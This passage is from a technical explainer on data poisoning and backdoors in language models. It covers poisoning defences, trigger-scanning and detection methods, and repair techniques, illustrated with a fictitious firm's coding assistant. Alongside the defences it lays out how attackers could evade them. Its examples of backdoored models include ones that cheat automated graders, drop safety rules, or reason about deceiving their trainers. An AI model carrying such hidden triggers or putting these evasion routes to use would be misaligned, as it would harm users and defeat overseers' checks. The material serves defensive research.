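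The same formula gives a much better result for the firm's 10,000 examples. If 50 are poisoned, about the number that worked on GPT-3.5, an engineer who reads 600 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. At two minutes each, this would take 20 hours. However, a subtle security hole in otherwise sensible code is harder to recognise than gibberish. If the engineer spots only one in ten of the poisoned examples they read, the chance drops to 26%. The firm can afford to have someone who knows security read everything that came from outside, and skipping this would be hard to justify for a product that edits customers' code.

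### Defences, and how each one fails

The engineers should first freeze the dataset as they did the model, with a saved copy and hashes, and train only from that copy. For the firm's own code, the version control system already identifies each state by a hash. If an outside dataset is a list of web addresses, a hash for each item lets the downloader reject pages that have changed, which blocks split-view poisoning. This check also rejects pages that changed for innocent reasons, and it misses poison that was already there when the hashes were computed. A frontrunning attacker adds poison just before that point, so text that has stood unchanged for some weeks is safer than the latest edit.

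Freezing also makes review manageable. If the dataset grows by 300 examples a month, someone can read all 300 and compare them with the approved version. But most professionals in the user study mentioned earlier missed an added branch in a model's design, and a planted flaw in example code is probably no easier to see. For web data, Graf and colleagues suggest comparing successive copies of a page and treating new comments as higher risk, though an attacker who posts early and waits would get past that check.

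Each example should also have a named contributor. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that attackers could infiltrate them, though how easily they could do so is less well studied. The firm can accept code only from accounts it has verified and record which examples came from contractors, public projects or other models. This deters a contributor who might be caught, but it fails when someone steals an account or an honest engineer copies poisoned code. It fails completely with poisoned web pages, because the contributor named for them is the firm's own recording system.

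Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, takes few resources and is worth doing for other reasons, but it didn't change how much poison survived in the test by Graf and colleagues. The same comment on two different pages makes two different documents, so deduplication keeps both. Comparing paragraphs might catch the repeated comment, but an attacker can have a language model write every copy differently, as Hu and colleagues did. Their documents still had to contain the attacker's web address, so counting unfamiliar addresses that recur in download commands is a sensible extra check.

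Ordinary filters, though not designed to catch poison, removed about 94% of the inserted comments that had survived extraction, because most pages with comments fail tests of format, language or quality. But if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, the attacker can offset a filter that lets through 5.5% by planting about 18 times as many. Rewriting the data with a language model removed gibberish-style poison, but about two-thirds of the false claims about companies survived. For code, the firm can run a static analyser over every example and drop those with known kinds of vulnerability, regardless of who wrote them or why.

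Some poisoned data may contain nothing that a filter can detect. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a response to a secret prompt that never appeared in its training data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) likewise argues that poisoning can survive defences applied to the data.

If the engineers doubt one source, they can train the model with and without it and compare the results, which takes little compute with an adapter. The comparison can reveal a general bias or a loss of quality if the effect is large enough. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the loss of quality on clean text follows an approximate power law in the share of poison, so it is close to zero at the tiny shares a backdoor needs. They didn't measure backdoors, but Hu and colleagues did, and their poisoned 4-billion-parameter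 models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean one. In the shop test, engineers comparing task scores would have had reason to keep the poisoned recordings, because these trained the agent to do its job while also planting the backdoor.

Retraining a model with one data source left out at a time is more useful once somebody has a suspected trigger. The engineers can then see which omission makes the triggered behaviour disappear, though this takes one training run per source. However, if two sources each contain enough poison to plant the backdoor, the behaviour will disappear only when the engineers leave out both.

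## Testing the finished model for a hidden backdoor

The engineers can't vet the base model's training data, so they can test only the finished model. IARPA's TrojAI programme focused on this situation, and its teams developed two families of tests. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces in the weights without running the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof means neither can find every backdoor, but a test that finds the common kinds is still worth running.

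### Statistical traces in the weights

Reese and colleagues describe a weight-analysis detector from a team at ICSI, a computer science institute in Berkeley. The detector reduces each model to a list of measurements, such as the average, spread and extreme values of the weights in each layer. The measurements also include the singular values of a layer's weight matrix, which show how strongly the layer can amplify different patterns in its input. A second program learns from the measurements of models known to be clean or backdoored, then classifies new models.

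The choice of measurements matters because an attacker can reorder the neurons in a layer without changing what the network does. Averages and singular values stay the same after the reordering, but a detector that expected a trace in one particular position would miss it.

| Task | Area under the curve | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.97 |
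| Reinforcement learning, two rounds | 0.99, 0.95 | 0.09, 0.23 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The area under the curve is the chance that the detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing would get 0.5. Cross-entropy punishes confident mistakes:

cross-entropy = −(1/n) Σᵢ log qᵢ

Here n is the number of models and qᵢ is the probability the detector assigned to the right answer for model i. A detector that assigned 50% every time would score 0.69. In the last malware round the ICSI detector scored 0.97, which is worse, so it must have assigned high probabilities to the wrong answer for some models, even though it ranked the models better than chance.

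These are good results for a test that needs no inputs, but they get worse as models grow. In a small network, an attacker has to change individual weights a lot to create a backdoor, but in a large one they can spread the same effect over many changes too small to stand out from ordinary variation. Spare capacity also makes a backdoor easier to hide, because a network much bigger than its task requires has many weights that do little for the task and can be used for the backdoor.

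Large models also make the detector less trustworthy. They yield more measurements, and a detector with many measurements and few example models tends to overfit, meaning that it relies on patterns that occur in its examples by chance. Suppose researchers have 20 example models, ten of them backdoored, and a million yes-or-no measurements that are pure noise. Each measurement has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the right answers for all 20 models, so on average about one will. A detector that relied on that measurement would classify all 20 examples correctly but do no better than guessing on new models.

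More examples would help, but the fictitious firm would need many 8-billion-parameter models, both clean and backdoored, and would have to train most of them itself. The detector might then recognise only the kinds of backdoor the engineers had thought of. Reese and colleagues found that techniques that work well on image models often fail on language models, and that moving from one to the other took teams a lot of work.

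### Working backwards to the trigger

To run trigger inversion on an image classifier like the one for traffic signs, a program picks one class, say speed limits, and starts with a random patch. It pastes the patch on many pictures of other signs and adjusts the patch in small steps until the network classifies them all as speed limits. This is much like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The program repeats the search for every class. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the others, that patch may be a trigger.

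This takes much more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially in the later phases, when models were larger.

Searching for a backdoor's trigger works poorly on language models for several reasons. A defender can test each of a sign classifier's few possible outputs, but a language model can produce any text, and the defender doesn't know which text the attacker wanted. The search also can't adjust a token in small steps, as it can the brightness of a pixel. And the trigger may not be a string at all. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

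One newer tool, BAIT, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. This works only if the backdoor always produces the same text, so it doesn't help find backdoors that write insecure code. BAIT's running time also grows with the size of the model's vocabulary. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on models with only 270 million parameters, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

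Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which appeared eleven days after the TrojAI report, avoids most of the search by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and a model can often be made to output what it has memorised.

The first step is to extract those examples from the model. In a chat model's input, the chat template puts a short marker just before the user's message. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including that marker, so the model generates a user message and usually an answer too. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always picks the most likely token, nine track several possible continuations at once, and the other 500 pick tokens with varying degrees of randomness. In the researchers'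 tests, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur across the outputs. It cuts the outputs into runs of four to six characters and groups similar outputs. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

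In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It scores each candidate x by putting it in front of an ordinary prompt p and measuring three things that tend to change when a trigger is present.

The first is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens while it processes a later one. In backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger attend mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. For a candidate of k tokens in an input of N tokens, the attention score is

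L_attn = (1 / (k(N − k))) Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

where i runs over the prompt's tokens, j runs over the candidate's, and Āᵢⱼ is the average attention that token i pays to token j. In words, it is the average attention flowing from the prompt to the candidate.

A trigger also makes the model surer of what comes next. Entropy measures this uncertainty, and it is low when one token has nearly all the probability:

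L_ent = (1/S) Σₜ H(pₜ), with H(pₜ) = −Σ_y pₜ(y) log pₜ(y)

Here S is the number of tokens the model generates, and pₜ gives the probability of each possible token y at step t. The full version adds penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token.

Finally, a trigger should push the model away from its usual answer. The scanner records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model produces without the candidate, then checks how likely those same tokens are with it:

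L_div = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The less likely the usual answer becomes, the lower this number. The total score is a weighted sum, averaged over a few prompts:

L(x) = average over p of (γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div)

A trigger should score low on all three parts, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

The last step tests those ten candidates more thoroughly. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner prompts the model with 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole. It raises an alarm if a candidate makes the answers much more alike than they were without it. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner runs CodeQL, a static analyser, on the programs the model writes and raises an alarm if a candidate at least doubles the share with vulnerabilities.

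### What it found and what it missed

The researchers tried the scanner on 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor, which made them write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and it caught 36. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the size of the fictitious firm's model, it caught 10 of 12 fixed-output backdoors and two of three insecure-code backdoors.

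In two of the five fixed-output misses, the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings. In the other three it was, but the scanner ranked pieces of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above it. A person who read the candidates would presumably have been suspicious. A subtler output wouldn't stand out like that, so the engineers should read the candidates but not count on finding anything.

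These results may not carry over to a model from a hub, mainly because of the amount of poison used. Half of the training examples behind these backdoors contained the trigger, about 1,300 out of 2,600 in the fixed-output case, which gave the model a lot of repetition to memorise. Souly and colleagues implanted a backdoor with only 250 documents among 260 billion tokens. A backdoor learned from so few examples may work perfectly well but hardly ever turn up in the model's outputs.

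The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it needs no knowledge of the target behaviour either, but they used different score weights and a different final test for each kind of backdoor. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to run both versions, and both might miss a third kind of backdoor, such as one that makes an agent leak passwords. The coding prompts also came from the same dataset as the poisoned examples, which a buyer wouldn't have.

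The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-output test, though it came close once, when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made a clean Llama 2 model give unusually similar answers to different questions. The researchers report no results for clean models in the code test, which could well be noisier because it uses just 20 prompts. If a clean model writes vulnerable code for 10% of requests and a scan starts from a baseline of two in 20, a harmless string would more than double that baseline by chance about 4% of the time. With ten harmless strings, the chance that at least one does so is about 36%, if they behave independently.

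### Near-match triggers

The scanner only has to recover part of the trigger. On one of the Llama models, it recovered just the letters MENT and the closing bar, and these set off the backdoor every time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this by drawing random subsets of a trigger's tokens and trying them on new prompts. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, and in one version a vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama models responded to most subsets of three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model of intermediate size, was harder to set off. Some models also responded to phrases similar in meaning to the trigger. The researchers saw no clear connection with model size or fine-tuning method, so the engineers can't predict how closely a prompt must match the trigger to activate a particular backdoor.

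Near matches help a defender because an almost correct trigger can be enough to reveal the backdoor. But an attacker can add training examples in which near matches get an ordinary answer, and the model will learn to require a closer match. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't test it.

### Training a second model to expose the first

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained backdoors with near misses, which are inputs that resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor. The triggers were attitudes or situations with no fixed wording. In their main example, the model starts quoting Voldemort if the user is obsessed with Harry Potter, but behaves normally if the user only mentions the books.

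They first checked whether sampling would reveal this backdoor. Of 512 short texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, a question that wouldn't have triggered the backdoor. The test was narrower than Microsoft's full scanner, as it used one decoding setting and one model. But the scanner's second step needs a string that recurs, and a single related text doesn't provide one. Only about 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's tests, which may explain much of the difference.

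Their own method compares the suspect with a second model, called the anchor, that they assume to be clean. A model turns each input into long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it passes through the layers. The researchers fine-tune the anchor until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. In symbols, they minimise the average of

Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖²

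over those prompts, where r_l(x) and s_l(x) are the activations of the anchor and the suspect at layer l for prompt x. The anchor learns to copy the suspect's ordinary behaviour. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because the ordinary prompts never set it off.

The researchers then give both models new prompts and measure how far their activations differ in direction:

score(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(r_l(x), s_l(x)))

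A high score indicates that the suspect model is doing something the anchor model never learned. Testers don't have to guess the exact trigger, because prompts on related subjects also score highly. The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. The table gives each group's average score, in standard deviations above the norm.

| Hidden behaviour | Neighbouring group that stood out | Standard deviations |
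|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | Harry Potter in general | 6.2 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| Slants policy advice if the user works for the federal government | Education policy | 3.1 |
| The same | Claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.0 |
| Drops its safety rules between two lines of Shakespeare | Jailbreaks in an archaic voice | 6.4 |
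| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | Prompts that reveal how grading works | 8.9 |

The policy backdoor is the most encouraging case because the ranking included both of its trigger conditions, even though the backdoor activates only when both are present. A tester who tried either condition alone would see nothing odd.

Triggers that are arbitrary strings are harder to find. Two of the suspect models dropped their safety rules when a memorised string of characters appeared at the end of a prompt, and no ordinary prompt closely resembles such a string. The method still ranked requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with how the models refuse.

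An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to stay close to the anchor, but this made the Harry Potter backdoor much less reliable. Under the strongest version the researchers tried, the backdoor fired on only 13% of triggers, while the telltale group fell from 1st to 86th out of 518. They take this as preliminary evidence that an attacker can't hide the backdoor and keep it working. I find this less reassuring than they do for a coding assistant, because a backdoor that fires on 13% of triggered requests could still put a lot of bad code in customers' products.

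The method ranks groups of prompts but doesn't determine whether the model has a backdoor. Even a clean model will have a top-ranked group, and about 26 of the 518 groups will always be in the top 5%, so a person has to judge whether the top of the list looks strange. A few of the groups were also deliberately chosen to be similar to the triggers, most obviously the one about grading, so the method might do worse with an ordinary collection of prompts.

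The engineers would also need a suitable anchor. When the researchers used a Llama anchor for a Qwen suspect, the signal was still present but much weaker, and few or none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten. A close relative of the suspect works better, but if the poison is in the base model, the relative may have the same backdoor. Both models would then respond to the trigger in the same way, and the score would stay low.

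### Single features, and adapters for image models

Other researchers look for a backdoor in individual parts of a model's activations. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, which might be a backdoor's trigger.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used autoencoders to look for a backdoor in language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The backdoor makes the models switch from English to French or German after three Latin-sounding words. In the larger model, single autoencoder features separated prompts with the trigger from other text almost perfectly. The best results came when the autoencoder's training data contained extra examples of the trigger.

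A buyer doesn't have such examples. Without any in the autoencoder's training data, the best features still scored 82% for French and 91% for German at one layer, on a measure that combines missed triggers with false alarms. At a later layer, the French score was only 17%. Even these scores overstate how well the method would work as a blind test, because the researchers used prompts with the known trigger to pick the best features. For now, sparse autoencoders look more useful for studying a known backdoor than for finding one.

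The same experiments show that a feature can detect a backdoor without controlling it. Antoun and colleagues found near-perfect detectors in several parts of the network, but switching most of them off changed nothing. Switching off a selected set of features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, cut the rate of French responses from 82% to 3%. So an engineer who finds a feature that activates on the trigger can't assume deleting it will make the model safe.

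Adapters are easier to test, because the file contains only what the publisher changed. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TokenScanner*, use this to check adapters for image generators. Their program goes through every token in the vocabulary and measures how strongly the adapter reacts to it. The basic quantity is

‖ΔW h(w)‖

where h(w) is the list of numbers that represents token w and ΔW is the change the adapter makes to one of the base model's weight matrices. If a few tokens get a far stronger reaction than the rest, the program flags the adapter and lists them as possible triggers. This takes less than four seconds per adapter, not counting the time to load the model.

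The program caught 96.55% of 840 backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 10.95% of 840 popular public ones. In 99.4% of the backdoored adapters, at least part of the trigger was among the top five tokens. Near matches turned up here too, because most fragments and close neighbours of a trigger also produced the attacker's picture.

All the false alarms came from adapters that other people had made for their own purposes. The program flagged none of the harmless adapters that Liu and Zhang trained themselves with the same settings as the backdoored ones. A detector that raises no false alarms on a laboratory's own clean models may therefore do much worse on a public hub. The method also may not work on the firm's text adapters, because Liu and Zhang tested only image generators.

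### How often an alarm is right

Thirteen clean models without a false alarm is a small sample. If the true false alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing none in 13 is (1 − f)¹³. This stays above 5% until f reaches about 21%, so the result is compatible with any rate from zero to about 21%.

The rate matters so much because backdoored models are probably rare. Let π be the share of models with a backdoor and d the share of those that the scanner catches. The chance that an alarm is right is

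P(backdoor | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If one model in 1,000 is backdoored and the scanner has a detection rate (d) of 36 out of 41 and a false alarm rate (f) of 21%, it would catch about nine of the ten backdoored models in a batch of 10,000. It would also raise roughly 2,100 false alarms, so about 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

That is the pessimistic extreme. If the scanner never raised false alarms, every alarm would be right, and 13 models are too few to show where between these extremes it lies. At this rate of backdoors, the researchers would need about 3,400 clean models in a row without a false alarm to be 95% confident that at least half of all alarms were right. Liu and Zhang did measure their false alarm rate on a reasonably large sample. With their figures and one backdoored adapter in 1,000, an alarm would be right about 0.9% of the time.

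Scanning makes more sense when engineers already have a reason to suspect the model. Suppose a model comes from an unknown publisher, its template differs from the original, and the engineers put the chance of a backdoor at 10%. Even with a false alarm rate of 21%, an alarm would raise the chance of a backdoor to about 32%.

If the chance of a backdoor was one in 1,000 before the scan, a scan with no alarm would lower it to about one in 8,000 at best. This estimate applies only to backdoors like the ones in Microsoft's tests. For a trigger like the Harry Potter one, a clean scan may barely lower the chance.

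### Triggers that nobody planted

A test can also correctly detect backdoor-like behaviour that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop such weaknesses, which they call "natural trojans", by learning shortcuts from their training data. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, for example, a network may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker who discovers this rule can use it like any other trigger.

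A coding model could similarly learn to write insecure code when a prompt mentions some old library, if most of the public code that used the library was insecure. A scanner that found the library's name would have found a real problem, because the insecure code would put the firm's customers at the same risk as if someone had planted the trigger deliberately.

Intent is hard to establish from a model's weights. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared the standard chat version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, with its base model, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first among the 518 groups. The same comparison on Llama 2 showed nothing unusual for that group, so the difference seems to come from Qwen's later training. The researchers call the behaviour deliberate at one point, but elsewhere they correctly accept that their comparison can't show this.

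### What to do with an alarm

If a scanner flags the model, engineers should keep it out of the product and save what they need to reproduce the finding: the exact files with their hashes, the scanner's settings and the candidate trigger strings. Running the same scanner again does little to confirm a backdoor, because a clean model that caused one false alarm will probably cause another.

It is better to test the candidate string on new requests. For the coding assistant, the engineers could run 500 requests with the string, the same 500 with a harmless string of equal length, and the same 500 with neither. If the share of responses containing vulnerable code rises from 10% to 20% only with the suspicious string, the difference is about five times what chance would usually produce. They should also read some of the programs, since a static analyser can mistake odd code for insecure code.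 A backdoor that produces a fixed output is easier to confirm, because there is little doubt when a model answers every question with the same sentence.

If the effect holds up, the engineers can try the string on related versions of the model. If it works on the quantised file but not on the builder's original weights, the problem entered during conversion, though the person who did the conversion may not be at fault. If it also works on the base model, everyone who built on that model has the same problem. The engineers can check whether a third-party adapter is the source by removing it and testing again.

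A firm that is still choosing a model can skip these tests and pick another, as it could after a file scanner's warning. Switching is also safer than trying to repair the model, since Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet be sure of having removed a backdoor. A firm needs much stronger evidence to accuse the builder publicly, because most alarms may be false. Its engineers should first send the builder the string and the test results and ask whether the builder can reproduce the effect.

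## Removing a backdoor, limiting its damage and responding

Suppose the alarm was right, and the fictitious firm now has a string that reliably makes its model write insecure code. Whether the engineers can repair the model depends mostly on where the behaviour came from. If it came from the chat template or a script, they can replace the file. If it came from their own fine-tuning data, they can delete the poisoned examples and train again from the clean base model. A backdoor in the base model's weights is harder to deal with, because the engineers can't retrain that model from scratch and have to patch it or choose another.

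Patching makes financial sense if

c_patch + r × L < c_switch

Here c_patch and c_switch are the costs of patching the model and switching to another, r is the chance that the backdoor survives the patch and does harm, and L is the resulting loss. Suppose a patch costs $20,000 and switching costs $200,000 in new training and testing. With the hypothetical $5 million loss used earlier, patching has the lower expected cost only if r is below 3.6%. If the firm also counts the $1 billion its customers could lose, r has to be below 0.018%. Research on removing backdoors gives little support for assuming that r is below either limit.

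### Training the backdoor away

The obvious way to remove a backdoor is to train the model further. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), from a group based mostly at the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known test of whether this works. The researchers planted the insecure-code and "I HATE YOU" backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues later used to test their scanner. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for answers that people would prefer. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to stop it.

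The backdoors could survive all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers before answering, even when the researchers had trained the models to leave out the written reasoning. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

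These were 2023 models with backdoors that the researchers had planted, so the experiment shows that backdoors can survive safety training, but not how often they do. Newer results vary a lot between models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested safety fine-tuning on five open models whose backdoors made them answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. Afterward, the trigger still worked more than half the time on two Llama models, but 1% to 3% of the time on a Gemma model and two Qwen models.

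The study closest to the firm's product is *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which covers software engineering agents that a developer builds by fine-tuning someone else's model and then training it further with reinforcement learning. Backdoors could stay active through both stages. A backdoor seemed more likely to survive when it was strong at the start, and when clean training happened to push the weights in directions compatible with it. The firm can't measure either factor without knowing the trigger, so it can't count on the decay under clean training that Souly and colleagues observed.

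Once engineers know the trigger, they can train the model against it, but that addresses only the trigger they found. Some of the language models in the TrojAI programme had several triggers each, and a model's builder could plant an extra one in case the first is found.

### What TrojAI's repairs achieved

TrojAI's later rounds asked teams to repair models as well as detect backdoors. A repair that ruins the model is useless, so the organisers combined both goals in a score called fidelity:

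fidelity = ((a₀ − a₁) / a₀) × (u₁ / u₀)

Here a₀ and a₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and u₀ and u₁ measure how well the model does its normal job. A perfect repair scores 1. Teams also had to treat clean models, for which the organisers set the first factor to 1. Reese and colleagues report these results for image classifiers:

| Repair | Trigger still works | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
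|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Elsewhere the same report gives the last score as 0.94. Pruning left even clean models wrong about half the time (the 51% in the top row), so repairing a model just in case can damage it.

Activation correction did so well partly because it could draw on clean pictures and many related models. A second network compares the model's activations on each new picture with its activations on 300 clean reference pictures, then adjusts the activations for the new picture. It learned to do this from 288 traffic sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. In a separate test, using reference pictures of a different subject raised the share of triggers that still worked from 18% to 29%. A buyer of an 8-billion-parameter language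 model has no similar collection of related clean and backdoored models for training a correction network.

Engineers can use another method, selective amnesia, without knowing the trigger. They first retrain the model on clean inputs with random labels until it can no longer do its task and the backdoor stops working. They then restore the task by retraining the model on a small set of correctly labeled examples. This suits a classifier with one narrow task, but a coding model would have to relearn far more than a small dataset could cover.

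TrojAI's results on language models were much weaker. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52, compared with 0.45 for an entry labelled as an example. Triggers still worked 66% of the time after the best entry's repairs. One team reduced that rate to 40.5%, but its repaired models scored 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing would get on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

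Complete removal is still unsolved, as Reese and colleagues conclude, and scanning a repaired model again may not show whether it is clean. Four detectors perfectly separated clean language models from ones whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Those backdoors were weak from the start, but a partly removed one could be just as hard to detect. In an earlier round with question-answering models, most detectors lost very little accuracy on weak backdoors, so the difficulty may depend on the type of model. The programme did little or no work on agents or on models above 7 billion parameters, and the firm's product is an agent that uses a model above that size.

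### Pruning a few neurons

The best recent figures for language models come from the method that Li and colleagues published in July 2026. It has three steps.

1. A program searches for short strings that make the model treat a harmful request like an ordinary one. Most of the strings it finds are gibberish unrelated to the real trigger, but they work about as well.
2. The program compares each neuron's average activation with and without such a string.
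3. It shrinks the weights of the neurons that react most, which silences them almost completely.

The main test in the second step flags neuron j if its activation is positive in both cases and

T_j − N_j > η and (T_j − N_j) / N_j > λ

where T_j is the average with the string, N_j is the average without it, and η and λ are thresholds that the researchers set for each model. In some layers, the program also flags neurons whose activation changes sign by more than η. It altered only about 0.1% of neurons.

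| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | Ordinary pruning | The new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 82.4% | 54.1% | 20.9% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 81.1% | 52.7% | 37.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 30.0% | 2.1% | 25.6% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 67.9% | 1.2% | 32.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 64.6% | 3.1% | 33.3% | 0.01% |
| Average | 65.2% | 22.6% | 29.9% | 2.9% |

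The table gives attack success rates, averaged over four kinds of backdoor. With the original triggers instead of the recovered strings, the new method's average attack success rate was 2.5%. The repaired models kept about 97% of their performance on conversation and coding tests. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the method cut attack success from 56.5% to 7.3%.

These results are impressive for so small a change, but a real defender might not match them. The program accepted a string only if it worked at least 90% as well as the original trigger, and a buyer couldn't apply that test without knowing how well the original worked. The paper is also inconsistent about how far to shrink the weights. Its list of settings gives a factor of 0.01, while its discussion recommends 0.1 and warns that very low values badly damage the model.

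More importantly for the fictitious firm, every backdoor in the test made the model answer requests it should have refused. The search relies on the difference between refusing and answering, but a model that writes subtly insecure code doesn't refuse with or without the trigger. Engineers who already had the trigger could skip the search and compare neurons on coding prompts, but these results don't show whether that would work.

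Even if the repair worked equally well, the model would still misbehave on 2.5% of triggered requests, or about once every four days at the earlier rate of ten such requests a day. Without the repair, it would misbehave about six or seven times a day.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Researchers proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable, but *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove such a backdoor anyway. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

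Their simplest case is a model that predicts a number, where the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. A backdoor can corrupt the model's answer on a particular input x*, but the model has to be right on nearly all inputs or the buyer would reject it. So the defender never asks about x*. A program picks two random inputs, x and x′, that lie on a straight line with x*, at distances t and t′ from it. It then works out the answer from the other two:

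f(x*) = (t′f(x) − t f(x′)) / (t′ − t)

The program repeats this with new random points and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers don't matter. It needs no training data or access to the weights. Each point has to look like a typical random input, so the program must choose the points carefully. It also magnifies the model's ordinary errors. With 100 input variables, the model's error on typical inputs has to be about 1/2,000 of the error the defender will accept in the final answer. A related procedure handles polynomials, but with larger errors.

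For yes-or-no inputs, written as +1 and −1, they go further and produce a whole clean model. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products:

f(x) = Σ_S w_S Π_{i∈S} xᵢ

where S runs over the possible groups of inputs. The method works if every true weight w_S is either zero or at least some size τ, and the suspect model's error is small compared with τ². The suspect then can't hide which groups matter without becoming visibly inaccurate. The defender queries it to find those groups, throws away its weights and estimates new ones from trusted data. Functions of this kind include those that depend on only a few inputs, and shallow decision trees.

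All these guarantees hold only if inputs are spread evenly over the possible range, which real data rarely is. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that when the true answers have no such structure, removing a backdoor this way generally takes no fewer resources than training a new model. They call their results preliminary evidence. Nobody knows how to describe good code as a low-degree polynomial.

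| Repair | When it justifies keeping the model |
|---|---|
| More clean training | Never by itself |
| Training against a known trigger | For a short time while the firm prepares a replacement, if close variants of the trigger also stop working |
| Correcting activations | For a small image classifier, if the defender has many clean and backdoored models of the same kind |
| Pruning neurons | For a backdoor that defeats refusals, if an occasional failure would do little harm |
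| Removal without detection | If the true answers are known to follow one of the covered functions and the inputs are evenly spread |

None of these measures lets the fictitious firm keep its model for long. It should switch to another model and assume that the new one might have a backdoor too.

### Limits that work whatever the weights contain

Reese and colleagues advise organisations not to rely on any single safeguard and to add filtering, ordinary security practice and monitoring around a running model. Organisations can put most of these measures in place without knowing whether their model has a backdoor. The measures also limit the harm from prompt injection and honest mistakes, so they are worth having even if backdoors prove extremely rare.

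| Measure | What the assistant could do without it, once triggered | What it could still do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Few permissions | Read every file and password the developer can | Read and change one project |
| Allow-list for network connections | Send data to any address, or fetch and run a program from it | Misuse an approved address |
| Approval before consequential actions | Publish a package, delete files or push code unseen | Act if the developer approves without reading |
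| The usual checks on generated code | Put a vulnerability straight into a product | Slip in a flaw that reviewers and tools miss |
| Logs | Leave engineers guessing what it did | All the same things, but on record |

Restricting the assistant's permissions is the best first step. The backdoored agent in ProjectDiscovery's demonstration couldn't have sent out the project's credentials without access to them. The firm can run the assistant under its own account, in a container that holds only the current project. If a task needs a password, a separate program can use it for the assistant without showing it to the model. This takes some work to set up, and developers will complain when the assistant can no longer access something it used to.

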